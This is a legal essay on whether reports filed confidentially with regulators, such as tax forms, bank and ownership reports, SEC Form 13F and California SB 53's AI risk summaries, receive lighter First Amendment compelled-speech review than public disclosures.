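# Confidential Filings with Regulators and Public Disclosure under the First Amendment

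## Who receives a mandated report, and how courts review compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech that a law requires of someone who would rather stay silent or say something else. The First Amendment limits such laws as well as censorship. Yet American companies routinely report to government about their taxes, investments and much else, and courts have rarely treated those reports as compelled speech. It is less clear whether the audience explains this, and whether courts should review a reporting requirement less strictly when only a regulator, rather than the public, reads the report.

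California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, requires disclosures both to the public and to a state agency. A large AI developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It must also summarize any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, but those summaries go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and are exempt from public-records requests. Legislators added this confidentiality late, and *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so whether confidentiality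 also makes the law easier to defend in court matters outside California as well.

### Three arrangements

A direct disclosure requirement makes a company address the public itself, as with the health warning on a cigarette pack or SB 53's published frameworks. A government reporting requirement instead makes a company file a report with an agency, which may publish the report or have to keep it secret. For example, a professional fundraiser for charities may have to file financial forms with a state office, and anyone may then read them. A report that the agency must keep secret is a confidential filing. Examples are income-tax returns, which tax authorities generally must keep secret, and SB 53's internal-risk summaries.

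The Supreme Court compared the first two arrangements directly in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). It struck down a North Carolina law that made fundraisers tell each prospective donor what share of their past collections had reached the charities. The Court said the state would do better to publish the financial forms that fundraisers file, which would inform donors "without burdening a speaker with unwanted speech during the course of a solicitation." Law professor Eugene Volokh (2018) points out in *The Law of Compelled Speech* that this reasoning assumes the state can require the forms. The assumption strongly suggests that the state has this power, but it is not a holding, because the Court was ruling only on the required disclosure to donors.

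### Why the Constitution protects silence

The rule against compelled speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In January 1942 the board had ordered teachers and pupils to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they regard the flag as an image that the Bible forbids them to bow down to. Schools expelled their children, and the parents risked a $50 fine and thirty days in jail. Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the majority that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or make people profess a belief in the official view. Jackson thought that a state would need even more urgent grounds to compel an affirmation than to compel silence. A "rational basis" was enough to justify regulating a public utility, but not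 enough where speech was concerned. Justice Frank Murphy, concurring, made an exception for speech that "essential operations of government" require, such as testimony in court.

In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule from reciting a message to displaying one. New Hampshire stamped "Live Free or Die" on its license plates and made it a crime to cover the words. George Maynard, also a Jehovah's Witness, believed that life is more precious than freedom. He taped over the motto, declined to pay his fines and served fifteen days in jail. The Court held that the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking at all," and that the state could not use Maynard's car as a "mobile billboard" for its ideology. New Hampshire had argued that the motto helped police recognize passenger cars. The Court answered that the pattern of letters and numbers already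 did so, and that a state must prefer the less drastic means. The state also argued that the motto fostered state pride, but the Court ruled that a state's interest in spreading an ideology cannot outweigh a citizen's right to refuse to carry the message.

The audience mattered a good deal in *Wooley* and much less in *Barnette*. In *Wooley*, the Court stressed that the Maynards had to show the motto to hundreds of people a day. In a footnote, it distinguished "In God We Trust" on coins and banknotes because people carry money in a purse or pocket and need not display it. The wrong in *Barnette* was the forced declaration of belief, and a child made to recite the pledge alone in the principal's office would have had nearly the same complaint. The founding cases therefore give privacy some weight, but they do not support a rule that government may compel any speech it promises to keep confidential.

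Both cases also concerned creeds, whereas most of what companies report is fact. This difference gives the government only limited help, because *Riley* held that compelled statements of fact burden speech just as compelled opinions do. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which concerned military recruiters at law schools, the Court repeated that principle but then called a compelled notice of a recruiter's room and time "a far cry" from the flag salute. Volokh reads the cases as leaving open a possible exception for facts told to the government, on which lower courts have split. Two courts upheld duties to report suspected child abuse, comparing them to the duty to provide information under the tax code. The federal appeals court in New York rejected prison guards' demand that an inmate inform on fellow inmates. It relied on *Barnette*, although the only listeners would have been officials.

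Volokh's best argument for some exception is practical. People must answer the census, register for the draft and fill in tax forms, and he doubts that every one of these requirements is the least burdensome way to meet its purpose. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all of them, they would strike some down.

### Five tests

A court that finds compelled speech must then decide how strong the government's justification must be, using one of five tests. They are listed here from the hardest for the government to pass to the easiest. The formulas for strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and *Zauderer* review come from *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). The formula for rational-basis review comes from *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for legislators.

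| Test | Formula | What the government must prove | Usual territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest | The interest is of the highest order, and no less restrictive rule would serve it | Laws that dictate the content of speech |
| Exacting scrutiny | The demand has a substantial relation to an important interest, and is narrowly tailored | It needs the information, and the demand fits the need, even if it is not the least restrictive one possible | Compelled disclosure of associations, such as donor lists |
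| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The law does real good and does not overreach | Commercial speech |
| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The required statement meets that description, and the burden on the company is modest | Compelled commercial disclosures |
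| Rational-basis review | The law is a rational means to a legitimate end | Very little: a plausible reason will do, without evidence | Regulation that does not principally concern speech |

Two of the tests are named after cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York utility regulator's ban on advertisements promoting the use of electricity because the ban went further than energy conservation required. *Zauderer* (1985) involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose this. Because *Central Hudson* dealt with a ban on speech and *Zauderer* with a required disclosure, many courts apply the first to restrictions and the second to compelled disclosures. Others, Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, treat *Zauderer*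 as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* when a disclosure does not qualify. A minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising, which would subject many product labels to a stricter test.

The choice of test usually decides the case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. Courts applied both tests to a California statute that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain categories of content. A trial court allowed it under *Zauderer*. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, classified the same reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked them. The parties in these lawsuits therefore spend much more effort on how to classify the speech than on whether the reports do any good.

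### Commercial speech, facts and controversy

A state must show that speech is commercial before a court will apply either of the advertising tests. Branum gives the two usual definitions of commercial speech: speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction," and speech that relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. Advertisements and labels fit easily, but a company's account of the dangers its product might pose to strangers fits less well, and the boundary is now in dispute. In a March 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically calls for strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit has "radically expanded" the commercial category.

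To get *Zauderer* review, a state must also show that the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. The "uncontroversial" requirement had little effect until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. California had required certain clinics, including some that try to dissuade women from abortion, to notify patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

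Lower courts have since disagreed about how far this reaches. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required phone retailers to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow; scientists disagreed about the danger, but the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts have been less willing to uphold cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in those cases scientific disagreement alone made the warnings controversial.

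Courts have similar trouble separating fact from judgment. The Ninth Circuit is considering two California climate laws together. SB 253 requires companies to report emissions data, and SB 261 requires them to report their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*, the court blocked SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. At the January 2026 hearing, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges probed where standardized data ends and "judgment-driven narrative" begins. The November order is weak authority because it lasts only as long as the appeal, but it is consistent with Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask for facts rather than judgments.

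These distinctions do not depend on who reads the report, and on one view they should not. Branum sorts disclosures by subject. A report about conduct that the government already regulates should get rational-basis review, while "speech about speech," such as a platform's account of its editorial decisions, may face strict scrutiny. In one of Branum's examples of the first kind, a firm that uses AI to screen job applicants must send evidence of compliance with discrimination law to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which then posts it publicly. Publication does not make the review stricter in that example, because the lenient standard depends on the report's connection to a rule about hiring. However, Branum is predicting what courts should do, and warns that recent lawsuits have put some regulatory disclosures in doubt.

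### Speech, association and the form of the lawsuit

Some of the best-known disclosure cases concern freedom of association, a First Amendment right separate from the protection against compelled speech. When a state demands a list of an organization's donors, the usual complaint is that people who fear exposure will stop giving. That harm depends on other people's reactions, whereas the harm in a compelled-speech claim is having to make the statement, whether or not anyone else reacts.

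In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers objected to a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. The Supreme Court unanimously found that the subpoena itself caused an injury, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court says anti-abortion center can fight subpoena for donors' names*, the centers called the subpoena part of an intimidation campaign by hostile state officials. Promising to keep the names from the public would do little to reassure a donor who fears those officials. Courts also review association claims under a separate test, exacting scrutiny, so a ruling on donor lists does not automatically apply to a company's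 report about its products.

A company that sues before the state has enforced a law often brings a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the law for everyone rather than excuse one company in particular circumstances. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on state regulation of social media, a facial challenge based on the First Amendment must address the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones are substantial compared with the legitimate ones.

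## Tax, cash and ownership reports to the Treasury

American companies had been filing tax returns for a generation when *Barnette* established a right not to speak. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal corporate return, rejecting the objection that it was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Most industries now have similar reporting requirements. Railroads report accidents, factories report chemical spills, and makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Companies have seldom challenged these requirements as compelled speech, so judges have seldom had to explain why the requirements are constitutional, and their explanations have been short.

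### Thousands of routine rules

The broadest explanation comes from *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), a challenge to a Maine law on pharmacy benefit managers. These middlemen run drug plans for insurers and employers and negotiate rebates with manufacturers. Maine suspected them of steering clients toward drugs that earned the managers more money. The law required them to disclose their conflicts of interest to clients, and to disclose and hand over certain payments from manufacturers. The managers' trade association sued on several grounds, including compelled speech. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, rejected them all.

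The three judges disagreed about how much analysis the speech claim required. Judge Juan Torruella accepted that the disclosures implicated the First Amendment, discussed at some length whether they were commercial speech (a "close question"), and upheld them under *Zauderer*. Chief Judge Michael Boudin and Judge Timothy Dyk thought the claim "completely without merit," and because they formed a majority, their concurrence controls on this point. They wrote that compelled speech raises a serious concern when a law forces an association between a speaker and a particular viewpoint, but that Maine wanted only "routine disclosure of economically significant information designed to forward ordinary regulatory purposes." They counted "literally thousands" of similar rules, including those for product labels, spill reports, carriers' accident reports, securities filings about corporate losses and,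 most obviously, tax returns. They thought it was a mistake to believe that such rules need "an extensive First Amendment analysis."

This is not a full exemption, because Boudin and Dyk still applied *Zauderer*, which they described as similar to rational-basis review. They thought the disclosures so clearly met the test that they declined to elaborate. They did not ask whether the disclosures were uncontroversial, which courts relying on *Zauderer* have had to do since *NIFLA*.

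*Rowe* is also an awkward precedent for confidential filings because the disclosures went from one company to another, not to a regulator. The list of routine rules also covers different audiences: labels are for shoppers, securities filings are for investors, and tax returns go only to officials. Boudin and Dyk did consider the limited audience relevant to the association's claim that Maine was taking its members' trade secrets without compensation. They answered, in part, that the statute required only limited disclosure to customers, but they did not make that point about the speech claim.

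### A lawyer's cash clients

*Sindel*, a decade earlier, did concern a report to the government. A business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must file Form 8300 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), giving the name, address and taxpayer number of the payer and of anyone on whose behalf the payer acted. In 1990 and 1991 Richard Sindel, a lawyer in Missouri, received $53,160 in cash for one client and two payments of $10,000 for another. He filed the forms but left out all the details that would identify the clients, explaining that disclosure would breach professional duties and legal privilege. The IRS issued a summons for the missing details, and a trial court ordered Sindel to comply.

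On appeal, the Eighth Circuit ruled partly for Sindel in *United States v. Sindel* (1995). After reviewing Sindel's private testimony, the court excused the lawyer from identifying the second client because doing so would have revealed a confidential communication. That ruling rested on attorney-client privilege, not free speech. The privilege did not protect the first client's identity, so the court had to decide whether the form unconstitutionally compelled Sindel to speak.

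The court rejected Sindel's compelled-speech claim in one paragraph. It wrote that courts had protected people from compelled speech only when the government made them spread a political or ideological message. It added that there is no right to stay silent when "essential operations of government" require the speech. The summons required Sindel to give the government information that clients had volunteered, the court said, "not to disseminate publicly a message with which he disagrees."

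That last remark is the best support in the older cases for treating a confidential filing leniently, but the judges did not say whether it would have been enough on its own. The opinion also does not mention *Riley*, a 1988 ruling about statements of fact, which was hard to reconcile with the judges' first reason.

*Sindel* approved a demand for a name and an address, but did not decide whether the IRS could demand a lawyer's suspicions about a client. A newer version of Form 8300 had a box to check if the payment was a "suspicious transaction," which included one with an "indication of possible illegal activity." The judges saw serious difficulties in making a lawyer give the government an opinion about a client, though they based their concern on the Sixth Amendment right to counsel. They did not have to resolve the issue, because only the second client's payments were on the newer form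 and privilege had already excused Sindel as to that client.

### One justice's phrase

The court in *Sindel* took the phrase "essential operations of government" from Justice Murphy's concurrence in *Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Supreme Court's flag-salute case. Murphy had joined the majority, but no other justice joined his concurrence. The phrase appears there as a qualification in a sentence mainly about the right not to speak.

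Murphy's one example, testimony in court, is a poor match for a confidential filing because witnesses usually testify in open court. Testimony is distinctive because courts could not try cases without it. Murphy also applied the exception strictly. In his concurrence, he granted that the salute might do some good but did not think it was "essential to the maintenance of effective government."

The Supreme Court has adopted Murphy's statement of the right to refrain from speaking, but the authority for his exception comes mostly from lower courts. The majority in *Wooley* repeated the right almost word for word and left out the exception. The court in *Sindel* revived the exception and noted that it came from a concurrence. When another appeals court quoted *Sindel* in 2014, it cited the words to *Barnette* without mentioning the concurrence.

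### Bank reports

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court did not reach the question of how the First Amendment applies to financial reports. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, along with the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. The Treasury could share a report with other federal agencies, but only in confidence. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued.

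The ACLU claimed that the reports would violate its First Amendment right of association by exposing its dealings to the government. The Supreme Court found the claim premature because the ACLU had alleged only that it kept accounts at a San Francisco bank. Nothing suggested that it handled the large sums of cash, or had the foreign accounts, that would trigger a report. *Shultz* therefore does not establish that bank reports satisfy the First Amendment.

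The Court did reject the banks' Fourth Amendment claim, for reasons people often have in mind when they say that a company must obviously answer its regulator. The justices pointed to a "settled sixty-year history" of taxpayers assessing themselves. They also quoted *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which held that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy." The test for demanding a report is easy to pass. An agency may demand one if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

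The justices also distinguished a precedent from Texas, where police had searched a house for books and papers about the Communist Party under a warrant that the Court later threw out. They wrote that the bank reports were different because "the information sought is about commerce, not literature." That distinction depends on subject matter, so a promise to keep the seized books confidential would not have saved the Texas search.

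However, a Fourth Amendment search claim and a First Amendment speech claim protect different things. The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains information. A company with no secret to protect may still object to being compelled to write an account it does not believe. That objection is weak when the company only has to enter a name and a sum of money, and it gets stronger as the company has to explain more.

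*Shultz* also recalls an older tax case that suggests how courts might handle a form that mixes proper and improper questions. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), a man with criminal earnings had filed no tax return, arguing that it would incriminate him. The Court held that he could have objected to particular questions on the return, but could not "draw a conjurer's circle around the whole matter" by filing nothing. The case concerned the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, but the approach carries over easily to speech. A company could contest a demand for its opinions but would still have to report the facts.

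### From tax forms to book ratings

Most of the later history of the essential-operations exception comes from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In that court's *United States v. Luther Arnold* (2014), a man convicted of rape had moved from Mississippi to Tennessee without updating his sex-offender registration. He pleaded guilty to failing to register. Later, representing himself, he argued that the federal registration law compelled him to speak.

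The court read *Barnette* and *Wooley* as barring the government from forcing people to affirm a religious, political or ideological belief or to carry such a message for it. Arnold had complained of neither. The judges relied on *Sindel*, "albeit in a different context," and noted that another appeals court had ruled that an offender has no constitutional right to keep registry information private. They affirmed the denial of his motion.

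The Fifth Circuit extended the exception from Sindel's report, which went to a tax agency, to Arnold's sex-offender registration without discussing the change in readership. That change matters because much of a sex-offender registry is open to anyone with an internet connection, so Arnold's report would warn his neighbors.

Ten years later the same court held that the exception did not cover a demand Texas had made of booksellers. A 2023 state law, meant to keep sexual material out of school libraries, required vendors to rate their library titles before selling to public schools. They also had to rate titles they had already sold to schools that were still in use. The possible ratings were "sexually explicit," "sexually relevant" or no rating. To decide whether a book was explicit, the vendor had to weigh how graphic the sexual content was, how often it recurred and whether a reasonable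 person would think it was intended to titillate or shock, and then apply community standards of decency. Vendors would send their lists to the state education agency, which would post them online. The agency could correct a rating, and vendors that did not adopt the correction could no longer sell to schools.

Two bookstores and several trade groups sued. Texas replied that the ratings fell within the exception for government operations. In *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit noted that the precedents were "limited" and that courts had applied the exception to sex-offender registration, IRS forms and the census. The court was willing to assume that rating books was part of an essential government operation, but it found the ratings "unlike any information to which courts have applied the exception." A vendor had to interpret each book in context and balance several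 factors, which went beyond "a mere disclosure of demographic or similar factual information." Texas could not rely on *Zauderer* either, because the ratings were neither factual nor uncontroversial. The court upheld a preliminary injunction against the official in charge of the scheme.

The court did not rely on publication when it refused the exception. It discussed publication in response to Texas's argument that the ratings were the state's own speech, answering that the lists would appear under the vendors' names and that readers would attribute the ratings to them. If Texas had kept the lists secret and used them only to decide what to buy, the vendors would have lost their complaint about being made to take a public position, a substantial part of their case. But they would still have had to pass judgment on thousands of books, and on the court's reasoning the exception would still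 not have applied.

In April 2024 the court declined to rehear the case with all its members sitting. A dissent described the law as asking vendors to "inform the State" about certain books and argued that there was "no basis" for striking it down. That description makes the requirement sound much like any other report to an agency, but it leaves out the weighing of factors, the part of the law that troubled the original panel most.

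### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to identify the owners of shell companies. Someone who sets up a company in the United States typically gives the state less information than a bank would want before opening an account. The Act therefore requires companies to report their "beneficial owners", the people who own at least a quarter of the company or exercise substantial control over it, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. For each owner, the company must give a name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document. The Act exempts banks, publicly traded companies and larger businesses, among others, but challengers say it covers more than 30 million companies. A violation can bring up to two years in prison.

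The reports are factual, and the public cannot see them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine noted in *Boyle v. Bessent* that Congress deemed the information "confidential." The exceptions are fairly wide. Federal agencies may request the data for law enforcement, intelligence or national security. State and local police may obtain it if a court authorizes them to seek it, and banks may obtain it if the company consents.

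Lawsuits followed in several states, and many included First Amendment claims, but they have so far produced very little First Amendment law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon came closest in *Firestone v. Yellen*, where seven people argued that the Act compelled their speech and interfered with their freedom of association. In 2024 Judge Michael Simon found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to succeed and refused to block the Act while the case went on. The ruling gives the government only limited support because it was preliminary and the plaintiffs had submitted no evidence.

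The plaintiffs in Alabama argued compelled speech and freedom of association under separate headings in their brief, published by Tax Notes as *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They won in March 2024, when Judge Liles Burke held that Congress had no power to pass the Act. That made it "unnecessary to decide" the First Amendment claims, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Small Businesses Cheer as Judge Strikes Down 'Transparency' Law*. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed about Congress's power and upheld the Act. It also held that the reports were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

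In the Texas case, where the plaintiffs included the Libertarian Party of Mississippi, the First Amendment claim was about association. The Center for Individual Rights' *Texas Top Cop Shop v Garland PI Motion* (2024) argued that Congress intended the Act at least partly to reveal the identities of political donors, and quoted a 2017 Senate speech by Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Act's sponsors. As with the pregnancy centers' donors, confidentiality does not fully address that kind of fear. The trial judge blocked the Act in December 2024, again on the ground that Congress lacked the power to pass it. The Supreme Court lifted that order the following month.

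In 2026 the Texas plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take up the case without waiting for the appeals court. Their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* raises Congress's power and the Fourth Amendment, but not speech or association. Their lawyers may think the First Amendment claims are weak, or they may have left them out only because the lower-court rulings gave them much stronger arguments on the other two issues.

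The dispute now matters less in practice because the Treasury rewrote the Act's regulations in March 2025 to exempt companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. The statute is unchanged, so a later administration could require domestic companies to report again. The Center for Individual Rights, which represents the Texas plaintiffs, calls the current situation "only a temporary reprieve."

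### Audience, fact or necessity

The courts that upheld these duties mentioned who receives the reports, their factual nature and the needs of government, often in the same paragraph. The outcomes of the cases are a better guide to which of these factors mattered.

| Decision | What the law demanded | Who would read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sindel*, Eighth Circuit | Names and details of clients who paid in cash | The IRS | Upheld |
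| *Rowe*, First Circuit | Conflicts of interest and payments from drug makers | Business customers | Upheld |
| *Arnold*, Fifth Circuit | A sex offender's registration details | Officials and, for much of it, the public | Upheld |
| *Book People*, Fifth Circuit | Ratings of books' sexual content | A state agency, then the public | Blocked |

The audience for the speech does not explain the outcomes of these four cases. *Arnold* and *Book People* both involved reports that the public could read, yet the same court decided them differently. The prison guards' demand that an inmate inform on others failed even though the audience was private. *Sindel* is the only one of the four decisions that gives weight to the absence of publication, though this came last in a short list of reasons.

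Factual content explains the results much better. All three of the demands that survived were for facts, and *Book People* relied on the difference between facts and judgments. That difference is less clear than the opinion suggests, because a tax return also requires judgment. Someone has to decide whether a dinner was a business expense and what an old delivery van is worth. If the exception covered only "demographic or similar factual information," much of the tax code would be constitutionally doubtful. A more plausible distinction is that taxpayers apply defined rules to their own affairs, whereas the Texas booksellers had to judge the decency of other people's writing. Under that distinction, the government could require a company to estimate its own losses or describe its own accident, but not to take the state's side in an argument about morals.

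Courts do not always allow the government to compel statements of fact, though. The inmate would have been reporting facts, as would the fundraisers in *Riley*. *The Law of Compelled Speech* offers a way to reconcile some of these cases. Volokh separates laws that insert words into something a person is already saying from laws that require a free-standing statement. The required percentage in *Riley* changed the fundraisers' pitch to donors, while a financial form filed with the state changes nothing they say to anyone else. Volokh thinks that free-standing demands for facts "may well be largely permissible," which would cover nearly every report to an agency, published or not. The distinction also helps explain why the Court in *Riley* advised the state to publish the forms itself.

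Some history weighs against Volokh's position. By his own account, the first state statute that any American court struck down on free-speech grounds was a modest disclosure rule, a Georgia law that required employers to give dismissed workers a letter explaining why they had lost their jobs. Such a letter is free-standing and mostly factual, and only one person need ever read it. Georgia's supreme court nonetheless refused to enforce the law in 1894, holding that employers had a "liberty of silence." The decision does not bind federal courts, but it shows that courts have not always treated business reports leniently.

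That leaves necessity, which the words "essential operations" seem to require, but courts have not tested it in practice. The judges in *Sindel* did not ask whether the IRS could catch tax evaders without Form 8300, and the judges in *Book People* assumed that the ratings were essential before ruling against them on another ground. This is understandable, because a court that took "essential" as seriously as Murphy did would be applying something close to strict scrutiny to every government form.

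Bowie (2019), in *The Government-Could-Not-Work Doctrine*, defends a version of the argument that avoids this. The paper surveys challenges to taxes, drafts, regulations and funding conditions from the founding onward. The Supreme Court usually rejected them, on the ground that government could not work if every objector had a presumptive right to refuse. On this view, government needs a general power to compel, so nobody has to prove that a particular form is indispensable. A court should ask only whether a compulsory law is arbitrary, is discriminatory or violates a specific constitutional limit. The argument is democratic as well as practical, since it holds that a majority should normally be able to set policy for everyone, including people who dislike it.

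This theory is hard to rebut as a defense of tax returns, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to what courts will do. First, Bowie acknowledges that the Supreme Court departed from this approach for about forty years after *Barnette*, and that its recent decisions treat compelled speech as presumptively unconstitutional, though the article argues that they are wrong to do so. Second, the theory would justify much more than tax returns. Texas could have used it to defend the book ratings, since a state that buys library books surely needs some way to choose them.

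Courts have nevertheless kept applying the exception to business reports. The D.C. Circuit relied on it in 2011 for reports of investment holdings that managers file with securities regulators. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), on drug-price reports in Oregon, cites both *Sindel* and *Rowe*.

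## Investment holdings filed with the SEC: Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011)

Who would see a report mattered more in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) than in any of the decisions on tax and bank reports. A hedge-fund manager did not want rivals to learn which shares it was buying. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the firm had to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it could challenge their publication.

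### Form 13F

Under a 1975 law, an investment manager that controls at least $100 million of certain publicly traded securities must file Form 13F with the SEC every quarter. The form lists each security's name, number of shares and market value. The SEC must publish this information unless it makes an exception.

A manager can ask the SEC to exempt it from the reporting requirement, or to delay or prevent publication of the information it reports, which the SEC calls confidential treatment. Either way, the manager must give the SEC enough information to judge the request. A manager seeking confidential treatment must identify the holdings, describe the investment strategy, and explain why publication would reveal that strategy too early. It must also show that publication would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and say how long the secrecy should last. The SEC keeps the information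 private while it considers the request.

Full Value Advisors objected to this preliminary step as well as to publication. Its head, Phillip Goldstein, had recently won a court case that ended an SEC rule requiring hedge funds to register. The firm bought stakes in small companies that it thought were undervalued, then tried to get their managers to raise the share price. In October 2006 it applied for an exemption, arguing that its holdings were trade secrets. Financial Planning's *Mr. Goldstein Goes to Washington...Again* reports that Goldstein compared them to the trade secrets of pesticide makers. Goldstein said of the quarterly report, "We filed but it was blank," according to Reuters' *Hedge Funds Step Up Challenge to SEC on Disclosure*.

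The SEC's *In the Matter of Full Value Advisors, LLC* (2010) quotes the firm's requests for confidential treatment. The firm argued that if other investors knew what it held, they would expect it to take action and would bid up the price, so its clients would pay more for any further shares. The firm did not raise free speech until May 2007, when it added that the filing requirement was "compelled speech." It said it had been unaware of this argument when it first applied.

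In January 2010 the SEC refused both the exemption and confidential treatment. Full Value had not identified its holdings, and the SEC said it could not judge the competitive harm without knowing them. The refusal would have required the firm to disclose the holdings within six business days, but the SEC's *Stay Order* (2010) suspended it so that the firm could appeal. So neither the SEC nor the public had seen the list of holdings when the case reached the D.C. Circuit.

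### Publication: too early to decide

Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for all three judges, considered disclosure to the SEC separately from disclosure to the public. The court declined to decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings because that part of the First Amendment claim was not "ripe." Under the ripeness doctrine, courts avoid deciding disputes that may never arise. They ask whether the issue is fit for a decision now and whether waiting would cause hardship.

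The judges accepted that the claim about publication raised a purely legal question, which usually favors deciding a claim. But Full Value had never made a proper request for secrecy, and the SEC might grant one. Waiting would not hurt the firm, since the SEC could not publish holdings it had never received. If the SEC refused a proper request, Full Value could go back to court before anything became public.

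The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011, and Full Value applied for an exemption again that October. This time it supplied a list of holdings, but the list dated from the end of 2006, and its arguments were essentially the same. The SEC rejected the request in a 2014 decision, *In the Matter of Brooklyn Capital Management, LLC*, named for an affiliate that had joined the application. The agency noted that Congress had chosen publication knowing it might have drawbacks, and concluded that the firm's challenge to publication was still unripe. The dispute lasted almost eight years without any court deciding whether the First Amendment allows the SEC to publish a Form 13F against the manager's wishes.

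### Disclosure to the SEC: a rational means

The judges did decide whether the SEC could require Full Value to give it the information. Full Value argued that this was compelled speech because, if the SEC rejected the firm's request for confidentiality, the SEC would have to publish the information and the firm could not stop it.

The court began with requirements that the Supreme Court had struck down, including the flag salute, the license-plate motto, a rule that newspapers print replies from political candidates, and an order that a utility mail another group's newsletter with its bills. The judges thought the SEC's demand did not raise the same concerns, because the Commission, "not the public," was the firm's "only audience," and Congress was trying to regulate securities markets, not to "manipulate the public debate." The judges compared the demand to other reports that government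 needs for its "essential operations," citing *Sindel*, the case about a lawyer's cash clients.

The judges added that First Amendment principles apply differently to securities regulation, especially "when disclosure is to the Commission alone." They asked only whether the requirement was a rational means to a legitimate end, and found that it was because the SEC could not decide whether information deserved protection without seeing it. They also rejected a claim that the SEC was taking the firm's property without compensation, in part because a trade secret keeps its value when the recipient must protect it.

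The D.C. Circuit wrote at the end of its opinion that "[m]ere disclosure to the Commission does not raise First Amendment concerns," adding that the firm did not have to address the public or endorse positions its managers opposed. Read alone, the quoted statement would mean that no report to the SEC raises First Amendment concerns, but the court had also checked that the disclosure requirement was rational and had given several reasons for its conclusion without saying which were necessary.

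### How much depended on the audience

A Form 13F is a list of shares and carries no ideological message, whether it is published or kept confidential. The lack of such a message would therefore support requiring public disclosure as well as confidential filing.

The court's point about securities regulation could also cover publication, but the authority for it is weak. The court took the main idea from Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in a case that the Supreme Court dismissed without deciding. It also relied on a passing remark in a 1978 Supreme Court decision that gave exchanges of information about securities as an example of communications that government may regulate. This part of the reasoning may be less secure today. Duke University's *What 21st-Century Free Speech Law Means for Securities Regulation* (2023) argues that the Supreme Court has grown more suspicious of required disclosures,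 and that its recent doctrine would allow judges to dismantle much of securities regulation.

Only the argument about the audience distinguishes disclosure to the SEC from publication, but the court did not hold that publication would require a stricter test. It postponed that issue because the SEC might grant secrecy, a reason unrelated to the strength of the firm's objection to publication. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit read the case the same way, noting that the D.C. Circuit limited its analysis to disclosures made only to the SEC.

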